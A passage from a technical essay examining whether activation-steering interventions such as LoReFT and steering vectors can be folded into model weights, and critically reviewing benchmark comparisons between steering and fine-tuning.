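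The later layers can absorb A instead. The folded network leaves the stream as it was, and each later matrix M that reads from it becomes MA. Later writes then need an adjustment, because MA would apply A to them as well, and the intervention acted before they arrived. A component that would have written u therefore writes A⁻¹u, and the next reader computes

MA(h + A⁻¹u) = M(Ah + u)

which is what it would have computed under the intervention.

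For example, let A = diag(2, 1), the matrix that doubles the first entry and keeps the second. Let h = (2, 3), u = (1, 0) and M = [1, 1]. The intervention turns h into (4, 3), the later write u makes it (5, 3), and M returns 8. The folded network leaves h unchanged and writes A⁻¹u = (0.5, 0), so the stream becomes (2.5, 3). The new reader, MA = [2, 1], then returns 5 + 3 = 8.

The folded version is much less compact than the intervention. In a 32-layer model with gated MLPs, each layer has five matrices that read from the stream (three in attention, two in the MLP) and two that write to it. Folding in a single edit made after layer 16 changes 113 matrices, seven in each of the 16 remaining layers plus the final matrix that scores the next token.

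LoReFT multiplies h by I + Rᵀ(W − R). This matrix has the same determinant as the much smaller matrix WRᵀ, so LoReFT has an inverse exactly when WRᵀ does. In the earlier worked case WRᵀ is 0, so there is no inverse, and nothing downstream can tell whether (4, 3) was originally (2, 3) or (50, 3). Training would rarely produce a WRᵀ with no inverse at all, so most LoReFT edits pass this test. (The constant Rᵀb is no obstacle, since it can go into an earlier bias as A⁻¹Rᵀb.)

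### Normalisation

Real transformers normalise the stream before each reading matrix. Llama models usually use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries. In the example with A = diag(2, 1), the intervened stream (5, 3) has a root mean square of √17, or about 4.12, so the reader now returns 8/4.12, or about 1.94. The folded stream (2.5, 3) has a root mean square of about 2.76, so the reader returns about 2.90 instead.

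The two networks no longer match because RMSNorm divides each hidden state by its size. Folding in a constant vector or a removed direction avoids this problem because it preserves the edited hidden states. Folding in A changes the hidden states and relies on the weights that read them to compensate, but those weights are fixed and can't correct for a division that varies from token to token.

The fold still works if A never changes a vector's length. Such matrices are called orthogonal, and they rotate or reflect vectors. For example, let A swap the two entries, and keep h, u and M as before. The intervention turns (2, 3) into (3, 2), and adding u gives (4, 2). In the folded network, A⁻¹u is (0, 1), so the stream becomes (2, 4). Both vectors have a root mean square of √10, and both networks return 6/√10, or about 1.90.

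Ashkboos and colleagues prove the general result behind this. Rotating a vector by an orthogonal matrix, normalising it and rotating it back gives the same result as normalising it alone. They can therefore rotate the embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream, undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it, and get a network with different weights but identical outputs. To compress a model, they choose a rotation that makes some entries of the stream matter little, then delete the rows and columns that handle those entries. The deletion preserves the outputs only approximately. In Llama-2 70B they removed up to 25% of the parameters and kept 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks.

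An intervention that rotates the stream after layer 16 changes the outputs, because the later weights were trained on an unrotated stream. Applying the theorem only to the later layers moves the rotation from the stream into their weights, making the intervention a weight edit that keeps the original architecture.

The theorem assumes RMSNorm without the stored scale that usually multiplies each entry after the division, so *QuaRot* (2024), which uses the same rotations to run models with 4-bit numbers, first absorbs those scales into the neighbouring matrices. LayerNorm doesn't commute with rotations because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, subtracting the mean singles out one direction. Folding the subtraction into the weights, as described above, removes this obstacle. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) also proves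 that normalisation commutes with orthogonal matrices and notes that it generally doesn't commute with other invertible ones.

Uniform stretching is also harmless. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its root mean square by the same number, so the two cancel. If an intervention rotates the stream by Q and also multiplies it by a positive number α, the later writes become Qᵀu/α and the readers become MQ. (Software often adds a tiny constant before dividing, which makes the cancellation very slightly inexact.)

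Few interventions fold this easily. LoReFT's matrix is orthogonal only if W = OR for some orthogonal r-by-r matrix O, in which case the edit rotates the coordinates within the chosen subspace. LoReFT's training doesn't enforce this condition, so a typical LoReFT edit on the residual stream doesn't fold by this recipe, even when it has an inverse and acts at every token. *ReFT* says that adapters can't easily be folded into existing weights and lists this as a drawback, but LoReFT has the same limitation on the residual stream.

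### Edits that generally don't fold

If A is singular, meaning it has no inverse, later writes can't take the form A⁻¹u. For example, A = diag(0, 1) sets the first entry to 0. The intervention turns (2, 3) into (0, 3), and a later write of (1, 0) makes it (1, 3). A folded network would need a stream that A turns into (1, 3), but the first entry of A's output is always 0.

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) uses an edit of this kind to reduce social bias. At every token in one layer, it multiplies the hidden state's component along a concept vector by a number λ and adds the result to the hidden state. With λ = −1, the value the paper uses to mitigate bias, the edit deletes that component and is singular. With λ = −0.5, it halves the component and has an inverse, but normalisation prevents an exact fold. With λ = −2, it reverses the component's sign, which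 is a reflection, so the edit folds exactly in a model with RMSNorm. Presumably nobody wants to use the method to reverse a bias, but it is strange that changing one number decides whether an edit needs new architecture, if that is supposed to be a difference in kind.

Non-linear edits can't be absorbed either, but for a different reason. *Learning to Steer* (2025) trains a small network to compute a different steering vector for each input to a model that handles both images and text. The network passes 4,096 numbers through 100 units with a non-linear function (tanh) and outputs a vector. A bias can't replace this network, because it is the same for every input. The large model's own MLPs are non-linear, but their units are already used for other computations. An engineer could add 100 units to an MLP, but that would change the shapes of its matrices.

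A gate that switches an edit on only when the input meets some condition is also non-linear. Suppose the toy network that multiplies by 3 gets an intervention that adds 2 to any result above 8. For inputs 1, 2 and 3, it now returns 3, 6 and 11. No single pair of stored multiplier and stored constant gives all three results. The mask on attention heads can be folded into the weights only because its gates are fixed in advance. *implementing activation steering* likewise lists difficulty with vectors that depend on the hidden states at runtime as a drawback of editing biases.

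Finally, a transformer uses the same weights at every token, so there is no obvious way to absorb an edit limited to certain tokens into them. Turner and colleagues add their vectors at only some positions and note that Li and colleagues add theirs at all positions. The phrase "virtual bias terms" therefore fits Li and colleagues' truthfulness method better than Turner and colleagues' method. *ReFT* edits a fixed number of tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, so it could not be folded exactly into the weights even if its matrices were orthogonal.

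Some models, including GPT-2, store a table with one vector for each position in the text and add the matching vector to each token's embedding. If an intervention adds a constant vector at positions 1 to 4 before the first layer, that vector can be added to the first four rows of the table instead. This doesn't work for the last four tokens of a prompt, because their positions change with the prompt's length.

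In these failures, no fold reproduces the intervention exactly for every possible input. Training might still find ordinary weights that approximate it well on the texts people care about. The table assumes an RMSNorm model with its stored scales already folded into the neighbouring matrices.

| Edit | Does it fold? | Where it goes, or what prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask on attention heads | Folds exactly | Zeros in the attention output matrix |
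| Direction removed from one matrix's output | Folds exactly | W becomes (I − ddᵀ)W, and any bias changes likewise |
| Same direction removed from the stream after every write | Folds exactly | Every writing matrix and bias, and the embedding |
| Constant vector at every token | Folds under conditions | The last writer's bias, if it has one; before layer 1, the embedding |
| LEACE eraser just after normalisation | Folds under conditions | The reading matrices, if they have biases |
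| Invertible matrix applied once to the stream | Folds under conditions | All later readers and writers, if the matrix only rotates, reflects or uniformly stretches |
| Direction removed from the stream once | Does not fold in general | The matrix has no inverse, and earlier layers have already used the direction |
| Non-linear edit, or gate that depends on the input | Does not fold in general | Stored matrices and biases are the same for every input |
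| Edit at certain tokens only | Does not fold in general | Weights are the same at every token, apart from position tables |

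## Do trained interventions and weight updates produce the same behaviour?

An exact fold has to reproduce an intervention on every possible input. For someone who just wants a model to do better at a task, it is enough that training an intervention and training the weights produce models that behave alike on the texts they care about. Several groups have compared the two since 2024, some with algebra and some by training both and testing the results. The scores are often close, but they are weaker evidence about the two kinds of edit than one might expect.

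### Small changes to the weights and to the hidden state

Adila and colleagues start from the gated MLP, which turns a hidden state h into W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h). Write g for W_g h, u for W_u h, and m for the intermediate result φ(g) ⊙ u, so that the output is W_d m. If someone changes h by a small amount Δh before the MLP, the output changes by about

W_d[φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_gΔh) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_uΔh)]

where φ′(g) is the slope of φ at each entry of g. If someone instead changes the three matrices by small amounts, the output changes by about

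(ΔW_d)m + W_d[φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

Both formulas are first-order approximations, so they ignore products of two small changes. The expressions in brackets have the same form, but the term (ΔW_d)m appears only in the second formula. It comes from retraining the MLP's last matrix, which an edit to the MLP's input doesn't change. Adila and colleagues conclude that an edit after the MLP can account for weight updates that an edit before it cannot.

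For example, suppose m is a single number and W_d is the column (1, 0). When m is 4, the MLP writes (4, 0) to the stream. Changing the column to (1, 0.1) makes it write (4, 0.4). With the original column, an edit to the MLP's input can change the 4, but the second entry will always be 0. An edit to the output can produce (4, 0.4) by adding a tenth of the first entry to the second.

The terms in brackets can't in general be matched exactly, because a single Δh would have to satisfy both W_gΔh = ΔW_g h and W_uΔh = ΔW_u h, and the intermediate vector usually has several times as many dimensions as h. But the MLP's *output* has only as many dimensions as h, so for any one token some Δh can usually produce a given small change in the output, including the part due to (ΔW_d)m. That Δh may depend on h in a complicated way, whereas steering methods train simple functions. The missing (ΔW_d)m term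 is therefore a good reason to put a simple edit after the MLP, but it doesn't rule out matching weight edits with activation edits in general.

### What the skip connection changes

An edit after the MLP can act on the MLP's output alone, or on the residual stream once the layer has added that output to it. Adila and colleagues edit the residual stream, which they call post-block steering. They point out that in a small Llama model the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the whole layer's output, and infer that steering the MLP's output covers at most 70% of what fine-tuning changes. This doesn't follow, because a component with a small magnitude can account for most of what training changed.

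Their better reason, mentioned earlier, is that a function of the MLP's output alone can't use what the skip connection carries. If the edit could add any vector, the two places would be equivalent, since both additions end up in the same sum.

The later place isn't better for every purpose, because a linear edit there can't always exactly copy a linear edit to the MLP's output. Adila and colleagues derive the copy's relative error as a weighted average of sin²θ, where each θ is the angle between one pattern in the desired shifts, taken across a sample of hidden states, and the patterns available in the full stream. The copy is perfect if every angle is 0 and fails completely if every angle is 90 degrees.

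Their Proposition 4.1 then compares post-block steering with weight training. It writes a layer as x + W₂F(x), where x is the incoming vector, F(x) is the MLP's intermediate result and W₂ is its last matrix. Training that matrix gives

x + (W₂ + δW)F(x)

and post-block steering with a trained matrix S gives

(I + S)(x + W₂F(x))

Training δW alone always leaves x unchanged, while training S alone can rescale x only by rescaling W₂F(x) in the same way. Training both can produce almost any linear combination of the entries of x and F(x), which neither allows alone.

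The paper illustrates this with an x and F(x) that lie along the same axis, where F is the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The unedited layer computes x + F(x), so it returns 4 for x = 2 and −2 for x = −2. Suppose the task requires 2x + F(x), which is 6 and −4. Weight training gives x + αF(x), and for x = −2 this is −2 whatever α is. Steering gives β(x + F(x)), and β would have to be 1.5 for the first input and 2 for the second. With both edits, the layer computes β(x + αF(x)), and β = 2 with α = ½ is correct for both inputs. (The general proof prints (A − I)⁻¹ where the algebra needs A⁻¹, but the result stands.)

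Adila and colleagues present this as a difference between steering and fine-tuning. But suppose the trained matrix acts on the MLP's output before the skip connection joins it:

x + (I + S)W₂F(x)

This is still an activation intervention, and it can't rescale x either. Suppose a network had a stored matrix after the skip connection, initialised to the identity. Retraining that matrix would be a weight edit, and it could do everything that post-block steering with a matrix can do. The proposition therefore seems to be about whether a module comes before or after the addition, regardless of whether it acts on activations.

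It also applies to less of fine-tuning than its wording suggests, because it holds F fixed, while full fine-tuning changes F too. An MLP with two ReLU units can compute x, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and could then rescale it. Fine-tuning also changes the matrices in the next layer that take the result as input.

### Benchmark scores

*ReFT* (2024) compared LoReFT, a trained intervention, with LoRA, a weight update, on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. LoReFT averaged 80.2% on commonsense questions and LoRA 74.7%, although LoReFT trained fewer parameters, equal to about 0.03% of the model's parameter count compared with about 0.8% for LoRA. On four arithmetic benchmarks, LoRA scored higher, averaging 46.9% to LoReFT's 42.6%. The paper suggests that arithmetic was harder for LoReFT partly because the answers are longer, which weakens the effect of an edit to the prompt.

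Adila and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four newer models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They used six benchmarks: BoolQ, Winogrande and ARC-Challenge for commonsense reasoning, GSM8K and AQuA for mathematics, and ListOps, which asks for the value of long nested expressions. Their intervention was a linear bottleneck of rank 8 after every layer, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters as the model has. Its average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. (In the abstract for the ICML conference, Adila and colleagues give a somewhat larger gap, 0.4–1.5%.)

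The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, for the three smaller models.

| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Post-block steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 |

The abstract says that post-block steering consistently outperforms LoRA, but LoRA did better than both steering and full fine-tuning on Qwen 3 4B. On Gemma, LoRA's deficit comes entirely from ListOps, where it scored 12.2 points below full fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points across five runs. LoRA beat steering on four of the other five benchmarks.

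The ReFT column is the most informative for the main question because it shows that two activation edits can differ more from each other than one of them differs from a weight edit. ReFT and post-block steering both edit the residual stream between layers, use linear functions of rank 8, and, in this experiment, act at every layer. Yet their averages differ by 3.8 to 10.2 points, while those of post-block steering and LoRA never differ by more than 2. The remaining differences between ReFT and post-block steering are that ReFT requires orthonormal directions and edits only some of the prompt's tokens. The choice of tokens seems the more likely explanation for the gap, though Adila and colleagues don't test it separately.

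Close scores can also be weak evidence of similar behaviour. Each Winogrande question has two possible answers, so guessing gets 50%. Gemma scored 51.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.8% with steering, which suggests that neither taught it the task. Even when both models have learned a task, they can reach the same accuracy by getting different questions right. On ARC-Challenge, the fine-tuned and steered versions of Llama-3.2-1B both scored 60.3%, but the questions they both got right could make up anywhere from 20.6% to 60.3% of the test. To find out whether the two edits produce the same behaviour, one would have to compare the models' answers question by question.

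Steering also did well under two other kinds of training. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns to follow requests, Llama-3.1-8B beat GPT-4 Turbo in 11.5% of comparisons with full fine-tuning, 11.3% with the best post-block steering and 10.5% with the better of two LoRA settings. The standard errors are about half a percentage point, so the order is uncertain. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 10.2% on GSM8K before training, 84.7% after training with steering and 81.5% after training with LoRA.

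### Training both at once

Training weight updates and post-block steering together mostly didn't help at first, though it should if the two can express different functions. Adila and colleagues explain that both updates learn to correct the same errors early in training. On real data, the two updates ended up shifting the residual stream in nearly the same directions, so the researchers constrained the steering module's outputs to be orthogonal to those of the LoRA update.

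The paper reports a gain of up to 3.8% from this joint method. Its only published result that matches this figure is BoolQ on Llama-3.2-1B, where joint training scored 88.5% and a rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. But a rank-16 LoRA alone scored 88.4%, with only slightly more trained parameters than the joint method (0.9% of the model's, against 0.79%). Over nine combinations of model and benchmark, the joint method beat the best single method four times, by at most 0.6 points, tied once and lost four times.

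So there is little evidence yet that the two kinds of update have complementary roles in practice. The proposition could still be right about a single layer, because a deep network has many other ways to rescale x. Adila and colleagues say that their link between weight updates and interventions is local and first-order, and may not hold for large changes. They add that their experiments don't separate the effect of editing after the skip connection from that of editing every layer.

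### Similar curves from three kinds of edit

Xu and colleagues compare the effect of edits at many strengths, not just at the strength that gives the best score. As described earlier, they treat steering as an update to the bias alone, and a single formula covers it along with weight tuning and LoRA:

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

The multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the edit's strength. After training, the researchers can strengthen or weaken the edit, or reverse it with a negative multiplier.

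Each prompt has two prepared answers, one that shows the target trait (such as seeking power) and one that shows its opposite. *Preference* is the natural logarithm of the first answer's probability divided by the second's. *Utility* is the log-odds of their combined probability. For example, if the model gives the first answer a probability of 3% and the second 1%, preference is ln(3/1), or about 1.10, and utility is ln(0.04/0.96), or about −3.18. Suppose a stronger edit changes the probabilities to 0.6% and 0.1%. Preference rises to 1.79 because the ratio is now 6 to 1, but utility falls to −4.95 because the model has become less likely to give either answer.

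Xu and colleagues interpret falling utility as a loss of competence, such as incoherent text or ignored instructions. But utility, as they measure it, also falls when a model moves to a third answer that is good.

Xu and colleagues edited layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested them on a personality questionnaire, prompts about power-seeking and ten concepts from the AxBench steering benchmark. All three kinds of edit gave similarly shaped curves. Preference rose almost linearly while the multiplier was small, then levelled off. Utility was highest near a multiplier of 0 and fell in both directions. They suggest that strong edits of any kind push hidden states away from the region where activations normally lie, so later layers handle them badly.

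Some of this similarity comes from the set-up. The prepared answers fix the text, and the edit acts at one layer, so the input to that layer doesn't depend on the multiplier. By the formula, the rest of the network then receives h + mΔh for every edit, where Δh is fixed for a given text and token. For steering, Δh is the same for all texts, whereas for LoRA it varies. Both move each hidden state along a straight line as m grows, and it wouldn't be surprising if moving far enough along most such lines hurt the model's performance.

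Xu and colleagues also fit a curve to the measurements and get an R² above 0.95 in most cases, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Their formula for preference is

(αm + β)D(m) + b, with D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

where m₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative m. That makes nine adjustable numbers for a smooth curve that bends a few times. A good fit shows that the formula is flexible enough to describe all three kinds of edit. It is weak evidence that they work in the same way inside the model, particularly since Shih and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, found two edits that gave similar answers with vectors pointing in quite different directions.

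In a less prominent but perhaps more useful result from the same paper, whether an edit was trained made far more difference on the personality test than whether it was a vector or a change to a matrix. The unedited Gemma model scored 50%, and a steering vector computed by subtracting average activations raised that only to 53%. A vector trained with the ordinary fine-tuning objective scored 97%, and LoRA and weight tuning with the same objective each scored 100%. Qwen showed much the same pattern, with 55% for the untrained vector and 97–99% for the three trained edits. People who compare steering with fine-tuning often compare an untrained vector with trained weights, and may then mistake an effect of training for a difference between vectors and weight changes.

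### One vector per layer

Steering adds the same vector to every hidden state, which makes it a much more limited edit than LoRA. In their bias-only study, Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, a rank-4 LoRA, or all the weights on one of two sets of mathematics problems. The model earned a reward for giving the correct answer in a box. In the published version, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) report that the vectors match the accuracy of fully trained models, and that they add only about 0.0016% to the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model.

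The results in the first version of the study, from May 2025, are more mixed. Across 16 comparisons, covering four models and four pairings of training and test problems, the vectors scored higher than full training in five, the same in one and lower in ten, and were 1.5 points lower on average. Individual differences range from 6.9 points worse to 7.9 points better, so "matches" describes the average much better than it describes any given model. On Llama-3.1-8B, trained and tested on MATH, LoRA was still 3.1 points below full training, although the paper says that LoRA always closes the remaining gap.

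These are still striking results for so few parameters. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1% on GSM8K before training and 70.4% with the trained vectors. The 32 vectors probably did not teach the model arithmetic. The instruction-tuned version scored 66.0% before any of this training, so the base model probably lost most of its marks for not giving answers in the required form. An edit that gets a model to show its work and box the answer can produce most of the available gain, which would also help explain why such different methods reach similar scores.

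Sinii and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has and doesn't create new ones. Their stated assumption is that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. This is doubtful for deep networks, because a constant shift can change what later layers compute. For example, ReLU turns both −1 and −3 into 0, but if a steering vector first adds 2, the results are 1 and 0, so later layers receive different values for the two inputs. The conclusion might still be true, but the success of the vectors doesn't establish it.

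In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the same group (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) then studied how the vectors work by training a vector at one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many layers gave similar accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, but further tests showed that the vectors don't all do the same thing.

In the Qwen model, the vector at the last layer mostly made the answer more likely to begin with the word "To". When the researchers removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. A vector at the second-to-last layer did even better, and it worked largely in a different way. It kept over half its gain when it bypassed the attention step in the final layer. When it bypassed the MLP as well, it did about as well as the last-layer vector. So the MLP was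 transforming the vector into something that helped more than changing the first word did. Among other effects, the vector made the model more likely to write "calculations" where it would have written "solution", and to start a comment in Python code.

Vectors at earlier layers caused fairly similar average shifts at the end of the network, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 to one another. The average shift from the last-layer vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others.

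These edits are all steering vectors trained with the same objective on the same problems. If they can still raise accuracy by different mechanisms, similar accuracy can't show that a steering vector and a weight update work the same way. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* doesn't settle what full training does inside the model, including whether a fully trained model also gains much of its accuracy by starting its responses with "To".

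### A weight edit made from a steering vector

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use steering vectors to choose weight edits. One of their reasons is that software for running models efficiently is usually built for a fixed computation graph, which steering changes. They therefore treat an intervention as an architecture change, at least for such software.

Their method edits the output matrix of each attention head and the column through which each MLP unit writes to the stream. For such a component with weights W, the edit is

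ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and k̂ is Wᵀv̂, also scaled to length 1. The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the component's average output. If |g| is below a threshold, λ is 0 and the component stays as it was. Above the threshold, λ grows in proportion to the excess and takes the sign of g. With a threshold of 0.2 and a proportionality factor of 5, components with g equal to 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 would get strengths of 1.5, 0 and −0.5.

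This isn't a fold of the original steering vector. For an input h, the component's output along v̂ was v̂ᵀWh. Substituting the definition of k̂ shows that after the edit it is

(1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖) · v̂ᵀWh

so the edit multiplies whatever the component already writes in that direction. If the component writes nothing along v̂ for some input, the edit does nothing for that input, whereas a steering vector would add the same amount regardless. With λ = −‖Wᵀv̂‖ the multiplier is 0, and the edit becomes the removal of a direction, (I − v̂v̂ᵀ)W.

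Sun and colleagues compared the method with three kinds of activation steering, at settings that left the models equally good at unrelated tasks. On average it beat the best of the three by 17.2% at refusing harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards, by 9.8% at preferring true answers, and by 12.2% at shortening the model's reasoning. One of the steering methods did about as well at refusals on Mistral-7B, but not in the other two settings.

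This result doesn't establish that weight edits work better than activation edits, and the results for post-block steering might suggest the opposite. *Steer2Edit* differs from the steering methods in several respects at once. It leaves most components alone when only a few matter, its effect depends on the input, and it can act throughout the network, while two of the three steering methods act at a single layer. For refusals and truthfulness, the chosen edits fell mainly on a few attention heads. For shorter reasoning, they were spread over MLP units in many layers, which a steering method that adds one vector at one layer could hardly imitate.

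None of these advantages requires changing the stored weights. A hook could measure how much each chosen component writes along v̂ and multiply that part by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖ while the model runs. Apart from rounding, this activation intervention would produce the same outputs as the edited weights, and therefore the same scores.

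## Does acting only at chosen tokens or moments make an intervention more than an adapter?

A separate name for activation edits needs a reason other than formulas or scores. An appendix to *ReFT* explains why the paper doesn't present ReFT as another method of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the family that includes adapters and LoRA. The main reason is that PEFT frameworks "lack the notion of time or sequence". An adapter or a LoRA update changes the model's computation on every token, whereas ReFT edits activations at only a few prompt tokens. *What is representation finetuning?*, by the same group, calls the notion of time "the key".

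This is also why they class RED among the adapters: it acts on every token, including those the model generates. By that standard, switching RED off after the first four tokens of a prompt would make it something other than an adapter, even though its formula and trained parameters stayed the same. They don't apply the standard consistently, since they describe Turner and colleagues' steering vectors as acting at all positions too but don't call those adapters.

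### A mask can be part of a module

In ReFT's own notation, an intervention returns Φ(h) if the token's position is in P, and h otherwise. That is the same as

h + m(Φ(h) − h)

where m is 1 at the positions in P and 0 everywhere else. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens and the intervention covers the first two and the last two. Then m is 1 for tokens 1, 2, 9 and 10, and 0 for the six between them and for everything the model writes afterwards. An engineer can write this multiplication into the definition of a module. The module then needs each token's position and the length of the prompt as well as h, but transformers already use positions, for instance to stop a token from reading later ones.

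ReFT can also train a separate Φ for each position. The module then stores a table of parameters indexed by position, much like GPT-2's position table. The ReFT paper also describes possible schedules, such as editing the first token at some early layers and the last token at some later ones. A fixed schedule needs a bigger table of 1s and 0s, with an entry for each layer and position, but no new kind of operation.

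Some ordinary architectures are just as selective. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a single MLP with many, called experts, and a small trained component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Ostermann and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or about 5.5%, on any given token. Most of its experts are inactive for most tokens, but they are still considered part of the architecture. The comparison isn't perfect, since a router selects experts based on the hidden state, while ReFT's mask depends only on position. But the router is still a module even though its selection method is, if anything, more elaborate than the mask's.

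So acting only at chosen tokens doesn't separate an intervention from an architecture change. The ReFT researchers were answering a narrower question, about PEFT, and their answer is mostly right for the adapters and PEFT software of 2024. It fits prompt-based methods less well. The ReFT paper counts these methods as PEFT too, and they put trained vectors at particular places in the sequence, usually the beginning. He et al.'s formula for prefix tuning obscures this because it describes how those vectors affect all the other tokens.

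The reply may even help the other side. As explained earlier, an edit made only at certain tokens generally can't be folded into the model's existing weights. ReFT's selectivity, like the residual stream's lack of weights, is therefore a reason to think that ReFT adds something to the network.

### How much the choice of tokens matters

The choice of tokens can still greatly affect behaviour. Bao and colleagues trained steering vectors to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a model's answers. They compared vectors added at every token with vectors added at only four prompt tokens. Φ has the same form in both cases, so the formulas differ only in P.

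They then gave the steered models a small version of the arithmetic test GSM8K. Gemma-2-9B scored 93.0% without steering, 68.4% with the four-token vectors and 8.6% with the vectors at every token. Part of the gap between the two steered scores may come from weaker steering, because the four-token vectors also scored lower (0.49 against 0.64, out of 2) on a combined measure of how well the answers included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. On Qwen2.5-32B, though, the four-token vectors scored higher on both arithmetic (78.2% against 6.6%) and the combined measure (1.04 against 0.75).

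Bao and colleagues explain that a prompt-only edit works mainly through the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that attention can reuse them. The edit changes the cached results that later tokens use, but doesn't directly change those tokens' hidden states. The researchers also found that the best direction for a prompt-only vector differs from the best direction for one applied at every token, so someone with a good every-token vector can't simply apply it to the prompt alone.

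Editing a prompt's activations can control a long stretch of the text that follows. *What is representation finetuning?* describes removing the term Wh from LoReFT, leaving only the trained bias, and training a rank-1 version on a single example. When applied at almost every layer tested, this edit made a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reproduce up to 2,048 tokens from the start of *Alice in Wonderland*.

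These results are a good reason to report P along with Φ, but not to draw the line between adapters and interventions where the ReFT researchers do. Their line would make the every-token vectors in Bao and colleagues' experiment adapters and the four-token vectors interventions, even though most people in the field call both steering vectors.

### Eight criteria for adaptation methods

Ostermann and colleagues defend the distinction differently. They define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements, and treat the mechanism as secondary. They compare methods on eight functional criteria and conclude that steering has a distinct combination of properties.

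Some of the criteria concern behaviour. A method is reliable if it gives stable results when someone repeats it or slightly changes the input. It generalises if its effect carries over to settings absent from training, and it is specific if it changes the target behaviour without affecting others. The other criteria have more to do with the people using the method: how much computation and data it needs, whether they can combine several edits without interference (composability), how easy it is to use, and whether they can undo it.

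The table rates five of the methods. A plus means that studies commonly demonstrate the property, and a minus means that they systematically report a limitation or drawback. A zero can mean mixed evidence, strong dependence on the task, or little research. "Trained steering" includes ReFT, and "difference steering" uses vectors computed by subtracting activations for contrasting prompts.

| Criterion | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | LoRA | Trained steering | Difference steering |
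|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | + | + | + | + | + |
| Generalisation | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Specificity | − | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | − | + | + | 0 | + |
| Data efficiency | − | − | 0 | 0 | + |
| Composability | − | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | − | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | − | + | + | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues based the ratings on their reading of earlier studies, without new experiments, and call them "indicative rather than definitive". Some ratings seem inconsistent with the rest of the paper. For example, LoRA gets a plus for composability, but the main text describes composing several LoRA modules cleanly as a remaining challenge.

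Even if we accept the ratings, the biggest gap isn't between methods that change weights and methods that change activations. LoRA differs from trained steering on four criteria, but from full fine-tuning, which also changes weights, on five. Reversibility, which Ostermann and colleagues stress, doesn't distinguish steering from adapters and LoRA, because all three get a plus.

The remaining criterion, specificity, is the only one on which every kind of steering gets a plus and every other method gets a zero or a minus. Ostermann and colleagues support these ratings with different kinds of evidence. For difference steering, they cite a drop of only 2–4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which measures spillover. For trained steering, they cite ReFT's option to choose layers and positions. This repeats the ReFT researchers' reply, and it shows that precise control is possible, not that the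 side effects are small. Bao and colleagues' every-token vectors were also trained steering, and they lowered Gemma-2-9B's arithmetic score by 84 points.

Suppose an engineer folds a steering vector exactly into a bias the model already has. The outputs stay the same on every text, so the edit is as reliable, general and specific as before. We therefore cannot use behaviour to class the hook and the folded bias as different kinds of edit. However, the engineer may lose the ability to switch the edit off or adjust it from one request to the next.

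Ostermann and colleagues come close to this when they recommend full fine-tuning for changes that should be global and lasting, and steering for those that are "contextual, conditional, or temporary". This seems to me the most useful part of their case, but it is about who applies an edit and when, which the terms "weights" and "activations" don't describe very well.

### A strength set for each request

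The earlier toy network multiplies its input by 3. If it takes a second input, c, and adds it to the result, it computes 3x + c. With c = 0 it behaves like the original, and with c = 2 it behaves like the steered version. Changing c from 0 to 2 between requests changes no weights or operations. By the definitions used so far, c is an input, like the text. It isn't a weight, because it can differ from one run to the next, and it isn't an activation, because the network doesn't compute it.

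The strength of a steering vector can play the same role. In the formula h + c·a, a is a stored vector, and the person or program sending the request can choose c. An advocate of the original argument can correctly point out that the network needed a new operation before it could use c, and that operation is part of the architecture. But the value chosen for c is neither a new architecture nor a retuned weight, so the contrast between those two leaves it out.

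A steering vector's strength can change from a setting to a trained weight and back during a project. Bao and colleagues complain that earlier researchers trained the vector's direction but treated its strength as an "external constant", which they had to find afterwards by trial and error. For Gemma-2-9B on AxBench, vectors trained at a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.024 out of 2, compared with 0.788 for vectors trained at varying strengths. In both cases, researchers still had to select a strength for each vector after training. When Bao and colleagues trained the strength along with the direction, it became another trained weight, the selection step was no longer needed, and the score was 0.821. For some later tests they cut the trained strength to 80% and 50%, which made it a setting again.

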